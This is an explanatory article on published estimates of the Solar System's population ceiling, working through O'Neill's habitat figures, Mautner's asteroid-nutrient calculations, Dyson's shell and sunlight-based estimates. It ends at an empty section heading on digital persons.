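# How many people could the Solar System's resources support?

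## What the estimates measure

The Solar System's population ceiling is the largest number of people who could live at one time on its materials and sunlight. Physicists, planetary scientists and philosophers have calculated it in various ways since the 1970s. Their estimates range from tens of trillions, for people in roomy space habitats, to more than 10^23, if minds running on computers count as people. Although inputs such as the Sun's brightness are well measured, the estimates differ by a factor of about ten billion, mostly because researchers chose different resources to count and allowed different amounts per person. The ceiling matters to philosophers because it affects how much humanity would lose by dying out or, in Nick Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument, by settling space late.

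A trillion is 10^12, a one followed by twelve zeros. A quadrillion is 10^15 and a quintillion is 10^18. Today's population is a little over eight billion, or about 8 × 10^9.

Hardly any of these people would live on a planet. Most of the calculations put them in O'Neill habitats, which the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed in the 1970s. An O'Neill habitat is a large rotating cylinder in space, built from lunar or asteroid material. People live on its inner surface, where the spin simulates gravity. A Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a vast number of separate collectors or habitats that orbit a star and together catch much of its light. The older name, Dyson sphere, suggests a solid shell, but *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), for example, uses it for a swarm of habitats orbiting the Sun.

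The main argument for habitats over planets is that they need much less material for each square metre of living space. Earth has nearly 12 billion kilograms of rock and iron beneath each square metre of its surface, and almost all of it serves the people living there only by providing gravity. *Control of habitat's carbon dioxide level by biomass burning* (2019), a study of the air in closed space settlements, allows 10,000 kilograms per square metre for structure and radiation shielding together. By mass alone, a planet like Earth contains enough material for habitats with about a million times its surface area in floor space.

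### Dividing the supply by the need

The method is the same whatever the resource. Take the amount available, R, and divide it by the allotment, r, which is the amount assumed for each person. Do this for every resource that people cannot do without. The smallest result is the ceiling:

N = min(R_i / r_i)

where i runs over the resources. Whichever one gives the smallest number is the limiting resource.

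Suppose an asteroid holds a million tonnes of usable rock and metal and 2,000 tonnes of nitrogen, and each settler needs 50 tonnes of structure and half a tonne of nitrogen. The rock and metal could house 20,000 people, but the nitrogen could support only 4,000, leaving 800,000 tonnes of building material unused. Another million tonnes of metal would not raise that limit. Halving the nitrogen needed per settler would double the population to 8,000. Cutting it to a tenth of the original amount would provide enough nitrogen for 40,000 people, but the building material would then limit the population to 20,000.

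(The numbers are invented, but the problem is a real one. The same study of settlement air puts the nitrogen requirement at 47 kilograms per square metre. If miners process only as much rock as the structure calls for, nitrogen becomes the limit wherever the rock contains less than about half a percent of it. The paper expects miners to collect the nitrogen as a by-product, while conceding that asteroids are not rich in it and that it becomes plentiful only in the outer Solar System.)

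If the allotment is right, an estimate based on only one resource can set the ceiling too high but never too low, because a resource left out might run out sooner. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Newberry (2021) judges energy to be the most plausible limit on the Solar System's population and calculates from sunlight alone. That judgement may well be correct, but the calculation does not test it.

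The formula also treats each allotment as fixed, but in practice people would economise on whatever was scarce. Plankton already do something similar. They can substitute many trace metals for one another in their enzymes, according to *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), so several nutrients limit growth at roughly the same point. Engineers short of nitrogen would presumably look for thinner air or different crops before they stopped building. R is therefore a matter of astronomy, but r is a guess about technology. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) states that the number of people a space environment can sustain depends entirely on its life-support systems.

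### Stocks and flows

Metal, water, nitrogen and phosphorus are stocks. Their amounts are fixed, measured in kilograms, and people can reuse the same atoms. Sunlight is a flow, which arrives at a certain rate, measured in watts, whether or not anyone uses it. The formula divides supply by the allotment per person, so it works for both stocks and flows as long as supply and allotment use the same unit, either kilograms or watts.

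*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* reports that an atom of phosphorus on Earth can be recycled as many as 500 times before it leaves the biosphere. Light cannot be recycled, because once a plant or machine has used it, only waste heat remains. Recycling keeps a stock available for later generations, but it does not automatically let more people live at once. The allotment is whatever one person ties up at a given moment, including crops in the field, air in the room and waste awaiting treatment. Faster recycling helps by reducing the amount of waste awaiting treatment.

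Phosphorus is harder to keep in circulation than carbon or nitrogen, which pass through the air, because it has no significant gaseous form. On Earth, fresh supplies depend on slow geological processes such as the erosion of rock, according to *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025). A habitat would have virtually no such processes, so its residents would have to recover nearly all their phosphorus from waste for as long as they lived there.

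Stocks can also shrink. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) points out that burned rocket propellant can't be recovered, and that much of the rest would be built into homes whose owners would object to having their airtight walls recycled. A civilisation that lost one part in ten thousand of its nitrogen each year would have half of it left after about 6,900 years. Estimating how long a ceiling based on a stock would hold therefore requires a loss rate. A ceiling based on sunlight would hold for about as long as the Sun stays in its present phase, which Newberry puts at another five billion years. *Life in the Cosmological Future* (2005), by the chemist Michael Mautner, is unusual in including losses and duration in the definition. It lists the rate of use or wastage and the lifespan of the habitat alongside the resources and the needs of the organisms.

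### The inventory

The supply of sunlight is easy to estimate. The International Astronomical Union, or IAU (2015), adopted standard values of 3.828 × 10^26 watts for the Sun's total output and 1,361 watts per square metre for sunlight at Earth's distance. Earth intercepts that light over a disc of its own radius, an area of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres. It therefore receives about 1.74 × 10^17 watts, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

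Pitjeva and Pitjev (2018), in *Masses of the Main Asteroid Belt and the Kuiper Belt*, measured the masses of the rocky belt between Mars and Jupiter and the icy belt beyond Neptune. Menichella (2026), in *Mass Inventory of the Solar System Beyond the Sun*, compiled published masses for everything else, out to the Oort cloud, a distant reservoir of comets.

| Resource | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
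| Sun's total output | 3.828 × 10^26 W | IAU |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 W | Calculated from IAU values |
| Main asteroid belt | 2.39 × 10^21 kg | Pitjeva and Pitjev |
| Kuiper belt | 1.2 × 10^23 kg | Pitjeva and Pitjev |
| Seven largest moons | 6.2 × 10^23 kg | Menichella |
| Four rocky planets, Earth included | 1.2 × 10^25 kg | Menichella |
| Oort cloud | roughly 6 × 10^25 kg | Menichella |
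| All eight planets | 2.67 × 10^27 kg | Menichella |

The planets' masses are beyond dispute, and a separate table from the University of Rochester adds up to the same total. The asteroid belt's mass is less certain. Pitjeva and Pitjev estimated it from the belt's gravitational pull on the planets, using about 800,000 observations of planets and spacecraft. They modeled the 301 largest asteroids individually and represented the small ones as 180 moving points. Their stated error is under 1%, though Menichella allows a more cautious 20%. Either is much better than a 1990 estimate based on counts and assumed sizes, which was more than four times too high and would have inflated any population calculated from it by the same factor. The dwarf planet Ceres holds 39% of the belt's mass.

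The Kuiper belt's mass is less certain. *Evolution of INPOP planetary ephemerides and Bepi-Colombo simulations* (2021), which fits a different model of planetary motion, estimates it at 1.91 × 10^23 kilograms, about 60% more than Pitjeva and Pitjev's estimate. The Oort cloud's mass could plausibly be anywhere from one to a hundred Earth masses, and nobody has directly observed its inner part.

Not all existing mass is usable, either. Jupiter has 71% of the planets' total mass, and it is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are poor structural materials. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) cites 1.82 × 10^26 kilograms for all the rocky material in the Solar System. That is about 7% of the mass of the planets, and it includes the cores of the giant planets, which lie under thousands of kilometres of dense fluid.

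The published answers differ partly because they count different resources and allot different amounts to each person. Counting the planets gives about a million times as much mass as counting only the asteroid belt. The allotments vary even more. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) describes a hypothetical civilisation in which each person uses 500 million kilowatt-hours of motive energy a year, or an average of 57 million watts. Newberry gives a digital person 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Dividing the same sunlight by these two figures gives populations that differ by a factor of nearly three million.

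### Alive at once, or ever

A population ceiling is the maximum number of people who could be alive at once. Total lives, the number of people who live over some period, is usually far larger. It equals the number alive at once multiplied by the length of the period and divided by the average lifespan.

The total number of future lives can be far larger than the number of people alive at once. Newberry's estimate for a humanity that never leaves Earth assumes a steady population of 11 billion for a million years, or 10,000 centuries. If each person lives for a century, that makes 110 trillion lives, which Newberry rounds down to "at least 100 trillion". Somebody who saw that number out of context could easily mistake it for the population of a settled Solar System, but it describes Earth alone, with only a few more people than today. Newberry's unit, "lives per century", makes this mistake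 easier because it equals the number alive at once only if people live to 100. If they lived to 70, the same population would produce about 40% more lives per century.

Mautner's totals are in kilogram-years, the mass of living matter multiplied by how long it lives. A 50-kilogram person who lives for a century contributes 5,000 kilogram-years. Mautner's figure of 10^34 kilogram-years for the potential amount of life around the Sun is a sum over billions of years and includes all living things, not just people. A reader has to divide it by the number of years before comparing it with a population figure.

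### Ceilings, forecasts and targets

A ceiling is the largest population that resources would allow, a forecast is the population somebody expects, and a target is the population somebody would like. Newberry distinguishes ceilings from forecasts when discussing Bostrom's earlier numbers, which are estimates of how many people could exist rather than how many will. A population can stay far below its ceiling for reasons unrelated to resources, such as people preferring small families or staying on Earth.

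Population ceilings change because allotments change. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) notes that the economist Thomas Malthus warned of limits to population when fewer than a billion people were alive, and that later technology raised Earth's capacity enough to support more than seven billion. Prudent settlers would still keep their numbers some way below the ceiling. Spacecraft designers include a safety factor, the ability to support more people than the planned crew, and *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* notes that when a mission starts using this spare capacity, something has usually gone wrong.

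The best-known target belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin. Axios' *Bezos dreams of our space future* (2019) reported his plan for a "road to space" that would let a trillion people live and work there, in rotating O'Neill colonies near Earth. In December 2023, an interviewer on the Lex Fridman Podcast asked what he hoped for humanity hundreds or thousands of years from now, and he replied, "I would love to see a trillion humans living in the solar system" (*Transcript for Jeff Bezos*). His forecast is far smaller, with Fortune (2025) quoting him as expecting "millions of people living in space" within a couple of decades.

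Bezos also told the podcast that the Solar System's resources could "easily support" a trillion people. This is a claim about the upper limit on population, and anyone can check it against the inventory. Divided among a trillion people, the main asteroid belt alone would provide 2.4 million tonnes each. The Sun's output would provide 3.8 × 10^14 watts each, about 1/450 of all the sunlight that now falls on Earth. That is more than enough bulk material and energy, so if the claim is wrong, it would be because there is too little of a scarcer ingredient, such as nitrogen.

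## Calculating the limit from asteroid materials

### Rock and metal

O'Neill (1974) made the first detailed calculation of how many space communities the asteroid belt could supply, in *The Colonization of Space*. He assumed that the belt holds 4 × 10^17 cubic metres of material, about 1/2,500 of Earth's volume. His full-size community is a pair of cylinders, each 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across, and he estimated that it would contain 1.4 × 10^9 cubic metres of material. The belt would therefore be enough for about 290 million communities.

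O'Neill allowed for 200,000 to 20 million people in each community. Cylinders built from the asteroid belt would house between 57 trillion and 5.7 quadrillion people. Both totals assume the same rock and cylinders, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from population density.

His own headline claim was that humanity could grow to at least 20,000 times its 1974 size. The population was then 3.9 billion, so this means 78 trillion people, somewhat more than the 57 trillion calculated from his volumes at low density. The difference is small for estimates of this kind, equal to 16 years of growth at the 1.98% a year he assumed.

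O'Neill called the upper figure of 20 million the ecological limit, the most people a community can feed from its own conventional farming. He started from the work of the agronomist Richard Bradfield, who had grown enough in the Philippines to feed 72 people per hectare by planting several crops a year. Bradfield had a nine-month growing season and imperfect weather. For a habitat with a perfect twelve-month season, O'Neill calculated 143 people per hectare, on 3,000 calories a day with much of the protein from poultry and pork. The longer season alone would raise 72 to only 96, so the rest of the increase must come from better yields within the season. Two years later, in *Space Colonies*, O'Neill (1976) wrote that 111 acres would feed 10,000 people, or about 220 per hectare. At that density, the same farmland would feed 31 million people per community, and the belt's total would rise to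 nearly nine quadrillion with no additional asteroid material.

People at the ecological limit would live in apartments overlooking farmland. O'Neill's goal, however, was for later construction to thin the communities out to 1.43 people per hectare, which is still more than twice the average population density of Earth's land today.

Building bigger cylinders would make little difference to the limit. O'Neill thought that stronger steel and magnetic bearings might allow a radius of 16 kilometres and up to 700 million people in one community. But each square metre would then weigh 8 tonnes, compared with 7.5 tonnes in the smaller design, so a given amount of rock would make about the same area of land.

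Some advocates of settlement quote land area instead of population, and the published figures differ by a factor of about ten. O'Neill's 1974 numbers imply about 2,700 times Earth's land area, including farms. In 1975 testimony, reproduced by the National Space Society, an American pro-settlement group, he claimed more than ten thousand times from "only a few known large asteroids". NASA's *Space Settlements*, a design study from the same period, estimated about 3,000 times, based on a sphere 900 metres in radius with 6.5 square kilometres of living area and about as much farmland. Hopkins (2004), in *Future Earth Prosperity Will Depend on Resources in Space*, estimated that the asteroids could provide more than 1,000 times Earth's land area, and the moons of the outer planets a hundred times more.

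The ten-thousand figure is hard to reconcile with the 1974 design. Spread over that much land, the whole belt comes to about 1.6 tonnes per square metre, but the soil alone in O'Neill's cylinders weighs 2.25 tonnes per square metre. Lighter habitats are possible (the aluminium structure of NASA's sphere weighs under half a tonne per square metre, farmland included), but a small habitat needs heavy, separate shielding against cosmic rays. Another National Space Society page gives a version of NASA's estimate that assumes "13 km of total area per person", which looks like a slip for 13 square kilometres per habitat. Read as 13 square kilometres per person, it would leave room for only about 34 billion people.

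The planetary scientist John Lewis arrived at a larger population than O'Neill's. The Kurzweil Library's *Mining the Sky*, a description of his 1996 book, gives ten quadrillion (10^16) as the number of people the Solar System could ultimately sustain, without a derivation. Dividing the asteroid belt's measured mass by that number gives about 240 tonnes per person. O'Neill's densest case allots 70 cubic metres per person, or roughly 200 tonnes of rock. Lewis's figure is therefore about what one would get by turning the whole belt into O'Neill habitats populated to their ecological limit.

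That agreement could be a coincidence. Lewis may have assumed a heavier asteroid belt, because his 1997 textbook appears to be the source for a later estimate of 10^22 kilograms in carbonaceous asteroids alone. That mass would give ten quadrillion people 1,000 tonnes each. He may also have included moons and planets.

His later figures are much lower. According to a National Space Society review of *Asteroid Mining 101*, the near-Earth asteroids hold enough water for 500 billion people, and adding the belt raises this to 30 trillion, about 1/300 of his earlier ten quadrillion. Water can hardly be that scarce. If a tenth of the belt's mass were water, as in some meteorites, 30 trillion people would have about 8,000 tonnes each, enough for three Olympic swimming pools. Lewis must have allowed for far more than household use or counted only a small part of the belt's water.

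In *Why Asteroid Mining Makes Huge Dollars and Sense*, an article on Space.com, Lewis estimated that near-Earth asteroids could support 10 to 40 times Earth's population at the time "with all the necessary resources", or roughly 70 to 280 billion people. This is below the 500 billion estimated from water alone, as expected if another resource runs out first. Lewis calls the full set of necessary materials "demandite", which a review from the Independent Institute explains as the combined mix of elements that a civilisation has to mine to support itself.

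### Nutrients

In 2005, Mautner asked how much living matter the asteroids could supply. He began by measuring carbonaceous chondrites, which are dark, crumbly meteorites that contain water and organic compounds and resemble the asteroids settlers would mine for food and soil. He heated samples in pure water at 120°C for 15 minutes and measured what dissolved. A kilogram of the Murchison meteorite released 8 milligrams of nitrogen, as nitrate, and 5 milligrams of phosphorus. Each kilogram contains about a gram of each element, so over 99% of both stayed in the rock.

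Mautner also tried to grow organisms in meteorite extracts, and reviews the results in *Astroecology, cosmo-ecology, and the future of life* (2014). Algae grew far better in Murchison extract than in plain water, brine shrimp eggs hatched in meteorite extracts, and asparagus tissue grew too. The asparagus is weaker evidence because all those cultures also received ammonium nitrate and sugar. They show that the extracts supply some useful minerals and are not poisonous. They don't show that the meteorites supply enough nitrogen, the limiting nutrient in the 2005 calculation.

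The calculation applies the rule of dividing supply by need to each chemical element:

m_x = m_resource × c_x,resource / c_x,biomass

Here m_resource is the mass of rock, c_x,resource is the concentration of element x in the rock, and c_x,biomass is the concentration of x in living matter. The result, m_x, is the biomass that the rock's supply of x allows, and the smallest m_x across all the elements is the limit.

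Living matter, including its water, contains on average about 16.8 grams of nitrogen per kilogram. Murchison's 0.008 grams of soluble nitrogen per kilogram of rock is therefore enough for 0.48 grams of biomass. Phosphorus would allow 1.3 grams and potassium 40, so nitrogen is the limit. Mautner multiplied the 0.48 grams per kilogram by 10^22 kilograms of carbonaceous asteroids to get 4.8 × 10^18 kilograms of biomass. If each person needs 1,000 kilograms of biomass, including crops and all other living things, that supports 4.8 × 10^15 people.

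His other figure, 6 × 10^18 people, is over a thousand times larger because it assumes that industry extracts all the nitrogen in the rock instead of only the soluble part, which multiplies the supply by 125, and that the only living things are people, at 50 kilograms each. The second assumption is very strange, because a population with no crops, algae or bacteria has nothing to eat unless people can make their own food. The 2014 review does speculate about descendants with photosynthetic organs and a fully self-contained metabolism. Keeping the 1,000 kilograms per person and changing only the extraction would give 6 × 10^17 people.

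Both totals need to be scaled down, because 10^22 kilograms is more than four times the measured mass of the entire belt. The correction below is generous, since it assumes every asteroid is carbonaceous. O'Neill's estimate needs to be scaled up, because his volume of rock, at 3 tonnes per cubic metre, has only half the belt's measured mass.

| Estimate | Allotment per person | Published or implied population | With the measured belt mass |
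|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill, low density | 7,000 m³ of material | 57 trillion | 110 trillion |
| O'Neill, ecological limit | 70 m³ of material | 5.7 quadrillion | 11 quadrillion |
| Mautner 2014, soluble phosphorus | 10,000 kg of biomass | 100 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Mautner 2005, soluble nitrogen | 1,000 kg of biomass | 4.8 quadrillion | 1.1 quadrillion |
| Mautner 2005, all nitrogen | 50 kg of biomass | 6 quintillion | 1.4 quintillion |

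The 2014 row shows how uncertain the allotment of living matter per person is. Mautner noted that Earth has about 10^15 kilograms of living matter, or roughly 100,000 kilograms per person, and guessed that a well-designed ecosystem could manage with a tenth of that, which is ten times the 2005 allotment. Most of the remaining difference between the two estimates arises because the 2005 calculation uses the wet weight of living matter, while the 2014 one uses the dry weight, which is about a quarter as much. The chemistry matters less. The later estimate averages eight meteorites and takes phosphorus as the limit instead of nitrogen, but its yield per kilogram of rock, measured in wet weight, is only about a third lower. If settlers needed as much living matter as people on Earth have now, the soluble nutrients of the belt would support only 2.4 trillion of them.

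The largest figure in the table, 1.4 quintillion people, ignores housing, so it can't be taken as the limit. Divided among that many people, the whole asteroid belt would provide 1.7 tonnes each, while O'Neill's most crowded apartments need about 200 tonnes per person. Mautner maintained that construction materials would not limit the population, even at the roughly 10^23 people he thought the comets could feed, and cited Lewis on the metals in asteroids. But the belt would provide only 24 grams for each of 10^23 people, so they would have to build almost everything from comet material.

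### Air

Neither O'Neill's calculation nor Mautner's includes air, which is a serious omission for large habitats. O'Neill specified air with the composition and pressure of air at sea level on Earth. His two cylinders enclose about 2 × 10^12 cubic metres, and filling them takes about 1.7 billion tonnes of nitrogen, even allowing for thinner air near the axis. His 1.4 × 10^9 cubic metres of material seems to cover only soil and steel, because the structural figures in the same article give almost exactly that volume if half of each cylinder is land and half is window.

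If the whole belt contains as much nitrogen as the Murchison meteorite, one gram per kilogram, it holds 2.4 × 10^15 tonnes, enough to fill about 1.4 million communities instead of 290 million. The population falls to 28 trillion at the ecological limit and 280 billion at low density, which is less than Bezos's trillion.

The amount of nitrogen a habitat needs depends on its design. An O'Neill cylinder needs about 2,600 kilograms for each square metre of land, mainly because its air is kilometres deep, enough for a blue sky with clouds. NASA's sphere is smaller, and its air is half oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, so it needs about 100 kilograms per square metre. In the study of settlement air described earlier, the figure is 47 kilograms. At 47 kilograms per square metre and 143 people per hectare, the belt's nitrogen would support about 730 trillion people, well short of O'Neill's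 5.7 quadrillion.

The Murchison figure could easily be wrong for the belt as a whole. Ceres matters most because of its size, and Janhunen (2020), in *Terraforming the dwarf planet*, chose it as a settlement site because it has nitrogen. But the belt would need to be about 20% nitrogen by mass to fill all of O'Neill's communities, and no plausible asteroid contains that much. Settlers would have to bring nitrogen from planets or the outer Solar System to fill that many.

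### Losses

So far the sums assume that nothing leaks. Mautner treated losses the way a chemist treats decay. If a fraction k of the biomass disappears for good each year, then what remains of an initial stock M_0 after t years is

M(t) = M_0 e^(−kt)

If k is 0.0001, or 0.01% a year, a population of 6 × 10^18 falls to one after about 432,000 years. The starting population has little effect on this time. Rescaling to the measured belt cuts the starting population by more than three quarters but shortens the time by only about 14,000 years, because an exponential decline removes the first three quarters quickly.

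The alternative is to leave most of the asteroids alone and use them slowly. Mautner spread the material for 6 × 10^20 kilograms of biomass over five billion years, which allows 1.2 × 10^11 kilograms of new biomass a year. The population stops changing when losses equal this supply:

M_steady = supply per year / k = 1.2 × 10^11 / 0.0001 = 1.2 × 10^15 kg

At 1,000 kilograms per person, that sustains 1.2 × 10^12 people for the whole five billion years. Comparing this with 6 × 10^18 exaggerates the reduction in population, because the larger figure allows 50 kilograms per person and no supporting biomass. On that basis, the steady population is 2.4 × 10^13. Using the measured mass of the asteroid belt lowers the 1.2 trillion to about 290 billion.

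The estimate is only as reliable as the assumed loss rate, which can't be measured because no closed ecosystem of any size exists. In 2014 Mautner described a loss of 1% a year as low. At that rate, using only the soluble nutrients and assuming 10,000 kilograms of biomass per person, the asteroids would sustain ten million people for a billion years, or about a quarter as many after rescaling. Some of the lost matter could be recovered, though. Gas that escapes into space is gone, but a society running short of nitrogen would have good reason to dig out nutrients locked up in waste rock.

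### How soon growth would use it up

Population growth could reach these limits within about a thousand years. O'Neill calculated that the belt's material would last about 500 years if the population grew by 1.98% a year, and Mautner calculated that six billion people growing at 2% a year would reach 6 × 10^18 in 1,046 years. O'Neill presented his figure as a worst case and hoped that population growth would slow long before then. He added that the moons of the outer planets could provide enough material for another 500 years, but this is too optimistic if growth continues at the same rate. The Solar System's seven largest moons together have about 260 times the mass of the belt, enough for less than 300 more years.

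In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan argue that people should develop no more than one eighth of the Solar System and leave the rest as wilderness. Under exponential growth, use would go from an eighth to everything in only three doublings. Their limit would divide the populations above by eight, a much smaller factor than the difference between O'Neill's crowded and roomy communities. It would also give people some warning before they used everything. At O'Neill's growth rate, they would take about 400 years to use the first eighth of the belt and a little over a century to use the rest.

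## Calculating the limit from sunlight

If ten quadrillion people lived on the materials of the asteroid belt, each could have 38 billion watts of sunlight. Settlers who took planets apart for more building material could therefore support far more people before they ran short of light.

### Dyson's shell

*Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (Dyson, 1960) proposed a way to detect aliens. Dyson reasoned that an old technological civilisation would have grown until it used all the matter and energy it could reach around its star, and that telescopes could detect its waste heat as infrared light. To show that this was physically reasonable, he worked through the case of a solar system identical to ours, but stressed that he was not predicting our future.

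He took the mass of Jupiter as the available matter and the Sun's whole output as the available energy. If population and industry grew by 1% a year, he wrote, they would expand by a factor of 10^12 in "say 3000 years". The exact time is

ln(10^12) / ln(1.01) ≈ 2,780 years

so his rounding is fair. Using all of the Sun's output would take slightly longer. Dyson put human energy use in 1960 at about 10^13 watts, and multiplying that by the necessary 40 trillion takes 3,150 years. The growth rate matters much more than the starting point, since growth of half a percent a year would double these times.

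Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. This estimate looks high, because overcoming the planet's own gravity would take about 170 years of the Sun's output if Jupiter were equally dense throughout.

Dyson then calculated that Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, would form a layer of 2 tonnes per square metre. A modern value for Jupiter's mass gives 1.7 tonnes. He thought this layer, two or three metres thick, could be comfortably habitable and hold all the machinery for using the sunlight. But O'Neill's cylinders need more than four times as much mass per square metre, and Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium. All the rocky material in the Solar System, spread over the same sphere, would be only about five centimetres thick.

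Replying to letters the same year, Dyson said that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects", each in its own orbit, rather than the solid ball many readers had pictured. He called a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible". The Sun's gravity would squeeze a solid steel shell of this size about a thousand times harder than strong steel can bear. Thickening the shell would not help, because its weight would increase as fast as its strength. Separate objects would not have to bear this load, because they would be in orbit.

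Dyson gave no population figure, but his growth factor implies one. The world had about three billion people in 1960, so if all the growth were in population, there would be 3 × 10^21 people. Each would have about 130 kilowatts of sunlight and about 630 tonnes of Jupiter's mass.

### A figure from 1895

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who later worked out the theory of rocket flight, published a population figure 65 years before Dyson's paper. In his book *Грёзы о Земле и небе* (*Dreams of Earth and Sky*), the narrator visits the asteroid belt and asks the natives how many of them there are. In the English translation in *The Path to the Stars* (1966), one replies that the Sun could in theory support 3 × 10^23 beings like them, or 1.5 × 10^14 times Earth's population, which he takes to be two billion. He compares this to a cubic box as tall as the Ivan the Great bell tower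 in Moscow, filled with poppy seeds that each represent an inhabited Earth. At the height given in the book, about 53 metres, the box would hold almost exactly 1.5 × 10^14 seeds a millimetre wide.

These non-human beings have airtight skins and live in the vacuum, feeding by photosynthesis through green wings with an area of three to four square metres. Sunlight in their part of the belt is three to four times weaker than at Earth, so the wings catch about as much as one square metre would at Earth's distance. A sphere around the Sun at that distance has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. Tsiolkovsky doesn't show his working, but he seems to have allotted one of those square metres, or about 1.4 kilowatts, to each being.

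The beings also turn a sixth of their sunlight, about 17%, into food. Mautner says sugar cane has the best conversion rate on Earth, at 8%, while ordinary fields convert 1% to 5%.

In the same chapter, Tsiolkovsky wrote that an asteroid nearly six kilometres wide could feed about eight million of the natives, but no more than 3,000 people from Earth "with their wasteful economy" (quoted from another translation, *The Call of the Cosmos*). Applying that ratio to the total of 3 × 10^23 gives an estimate of about 10^20 humans.

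### How much sunlight each person needs

As with materials, the answer depends mainly on the allotment. People in industrial societies use about 10 kilowatts each, according to Mautner. If solar cells convert a tenth of sunlight into electricity, as Mautner assumes, each person needs 100 kilowatts of sunlight, and the Sun's total output could support 3.8 × 10^21 people. Without the conversion loss, the figure would be 3.8 × 10^22.

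Food alone could take up most of that. At O'Neill's ecological limit, each person has 70 square metres of farmland. In constant full sunlight at Earth's distance, this area receives 95 kilowatts, or about half that if the crops have nights. People could manage on much less sunlight only by producing food more efficiently than O'Neill expected, for example in factories.

Mautner allows 1,000 watts for each kilogram of living matter. At 1,000 kilograms of living matter per person, including crops, this comes to one megawatt each.

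Newberry instead starts with the 11 billion people assumed for Earth and multiplies by two billion, roughly the ratio of the Sun's output to the sunlight Earth receives. The result is about 2 × 10^19 people. Newberry doesn't give a figure for watts per person, but the calculation implies about 16 million, which is each person's share if 11 billion people divide Earth's sunlight equally. Most of this sunlight falls on oceans, clouds, ice and deserts, where it provides people with little food or power.

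Newberry describes the estimate as highly conservative, which is true of it as a calculation about energy. It starts from 11 billion people, a United Nations projection for 2100 rather than an estimate of how many people Earth could support. Published estimates of Earth's capacity range from two billion to trillions. Starting from a trillion would give 2 × 10^21 people for the Solar System.

The last column of the table shows how much building material each population would need at 240 tonnes per person, the amount the asteroid belt would provide for each of Lewis's ten quadrillion people.

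| Basis of the estimate | Sunlight per person | Population | Material needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial power use, no losses | 10 kW | 3.8 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^27 kg, about five Jupiters |
| The same, with 10% efficient solar cells | 100 kW | 3.8 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^26 kg, about half of Jupiter |
| Mautner, 1,000 kg of living matter each | 1 MW | 3.8 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^25 kg, half of all rocky material |
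| Newberry | about 16 MW | 2 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^24 kg, about the mass of Venus |

### Running out of rock before light

The first population in the table is impossible at 240 tonnes per person because it would need more than three times the mass of all eight planets. The second would need five times as much rocky material as the Solar System contains. Newberry's population would just about fit if settlers dismantled Mercury, Venus and Mars, which together contain enough material for 24 quintillion people.

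All the rocky material in the Solar System, including the cores of the giant planets, would be enough for about 7.6 × 10^20 people. The Sun's output divided equally among them would be 500 kilowatts per person. If each person needs less than that, materials run out before sunlight does, even for a civilisation that can mine Jupiter's core.

Newberry judges that energy is the most plausible limit. For biological people, whether that is right depends on how much of the planets settlers dismantle and how heavy their homes are. The report explains that the land area of planets and moons is not a limit, because people can build habitats in space, but it doesn't check whether there is enough material to build them.

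Habitats could be much lighter than O'Neill's. In a 1929 essay included in *The Path to the Stars*, Tsiolkovsky proposed long tubes of metal and glass, divided into airtight sections. He allowed 100 cubic metres per person and calculated that this would require 12 kilograms of oxygen and a vessel weighing 120 kilograms. The asteroid belt alone has enough mass to house 2 × 10^19 people at 120 kilograms each, the same number as in Newberry's estimate.

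But nobody could live in a home that light. Tsiolkovsky's calculation uses nearly pure oxygen at about a tenth of atmospheric pressure, which is too thin to breathe, and the 120 kilograms include no soil, water or shielding against cosmic rays. The astronomer Vasily Fesenkov, who wrote the introduction to the collection, also warned that tiny meteorites would destroy the greenhouses' thin glass almost instantly. Tsiolkovsky thought people could easily make the vessels ten times heavier. At 1.2 tonnes per person, the belt would house 2 × 10^18 people, still 200 times Lewis's number.

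### Building the collectors

Catching the light takes material too. Mautner estimated that a fleet of collectors a tenth of a millimetre thick, surrounding the Sun at Earth's distance, would need about 5 × 10^21 kilograms, which he considered close to the most that the asteroids could supply. The mass should be much larger:

2.8 × 10^23 m² × 0.0001 m = 2.8 × 10^19 m³

That volume weighs 2.8 × 10^22 kilograms at the density of water. In aluminium it weighs 7.6 × 10^22 kilograms, slightly more than the Moon and about 32 times as much as the asteroid belt. Mautner's figure would be right for aluminium about 0.007 millimetres thick, roughly half the thickness of kitchen foil. Using the whole belt would give a film about 0.003 millimetres thick and leave no material for homes.

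Collectors nearer the Sun could be smaller. At Mercury's average distance, they would need only 15% as much of the same film, but they would get much hotter and block the sunlight on its way to Earth.

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the solar-cell researcher Ian Marius Peters found that solar panels inside Earth's orbit would either overheat or block too much of Earth's sunlight. Panels outside it would stay cool enough to work well, but they would absorb sunlight that now escapes into space and send part of it back towards Earth as heat. A complete sphere could warm Earth by about 140°C. As a compromise, Peters proposed a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would produce 1.56 × 10^25 watts of electricity, about 4% of the Sun's output, and warm Earth by less than 3°C.

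At 10 kilowatts of electricity each, that would be enough for 1.6 × 10^21 people. Keeping Earth habitable would reduce the population in the first row of the table by about 96%. Materials would still set a lower limit, because homes for 1.6 × 10^21 people at 240 tonnes each would take twice as much rocky material as exists. The panels would also need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon.

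### Digital persons

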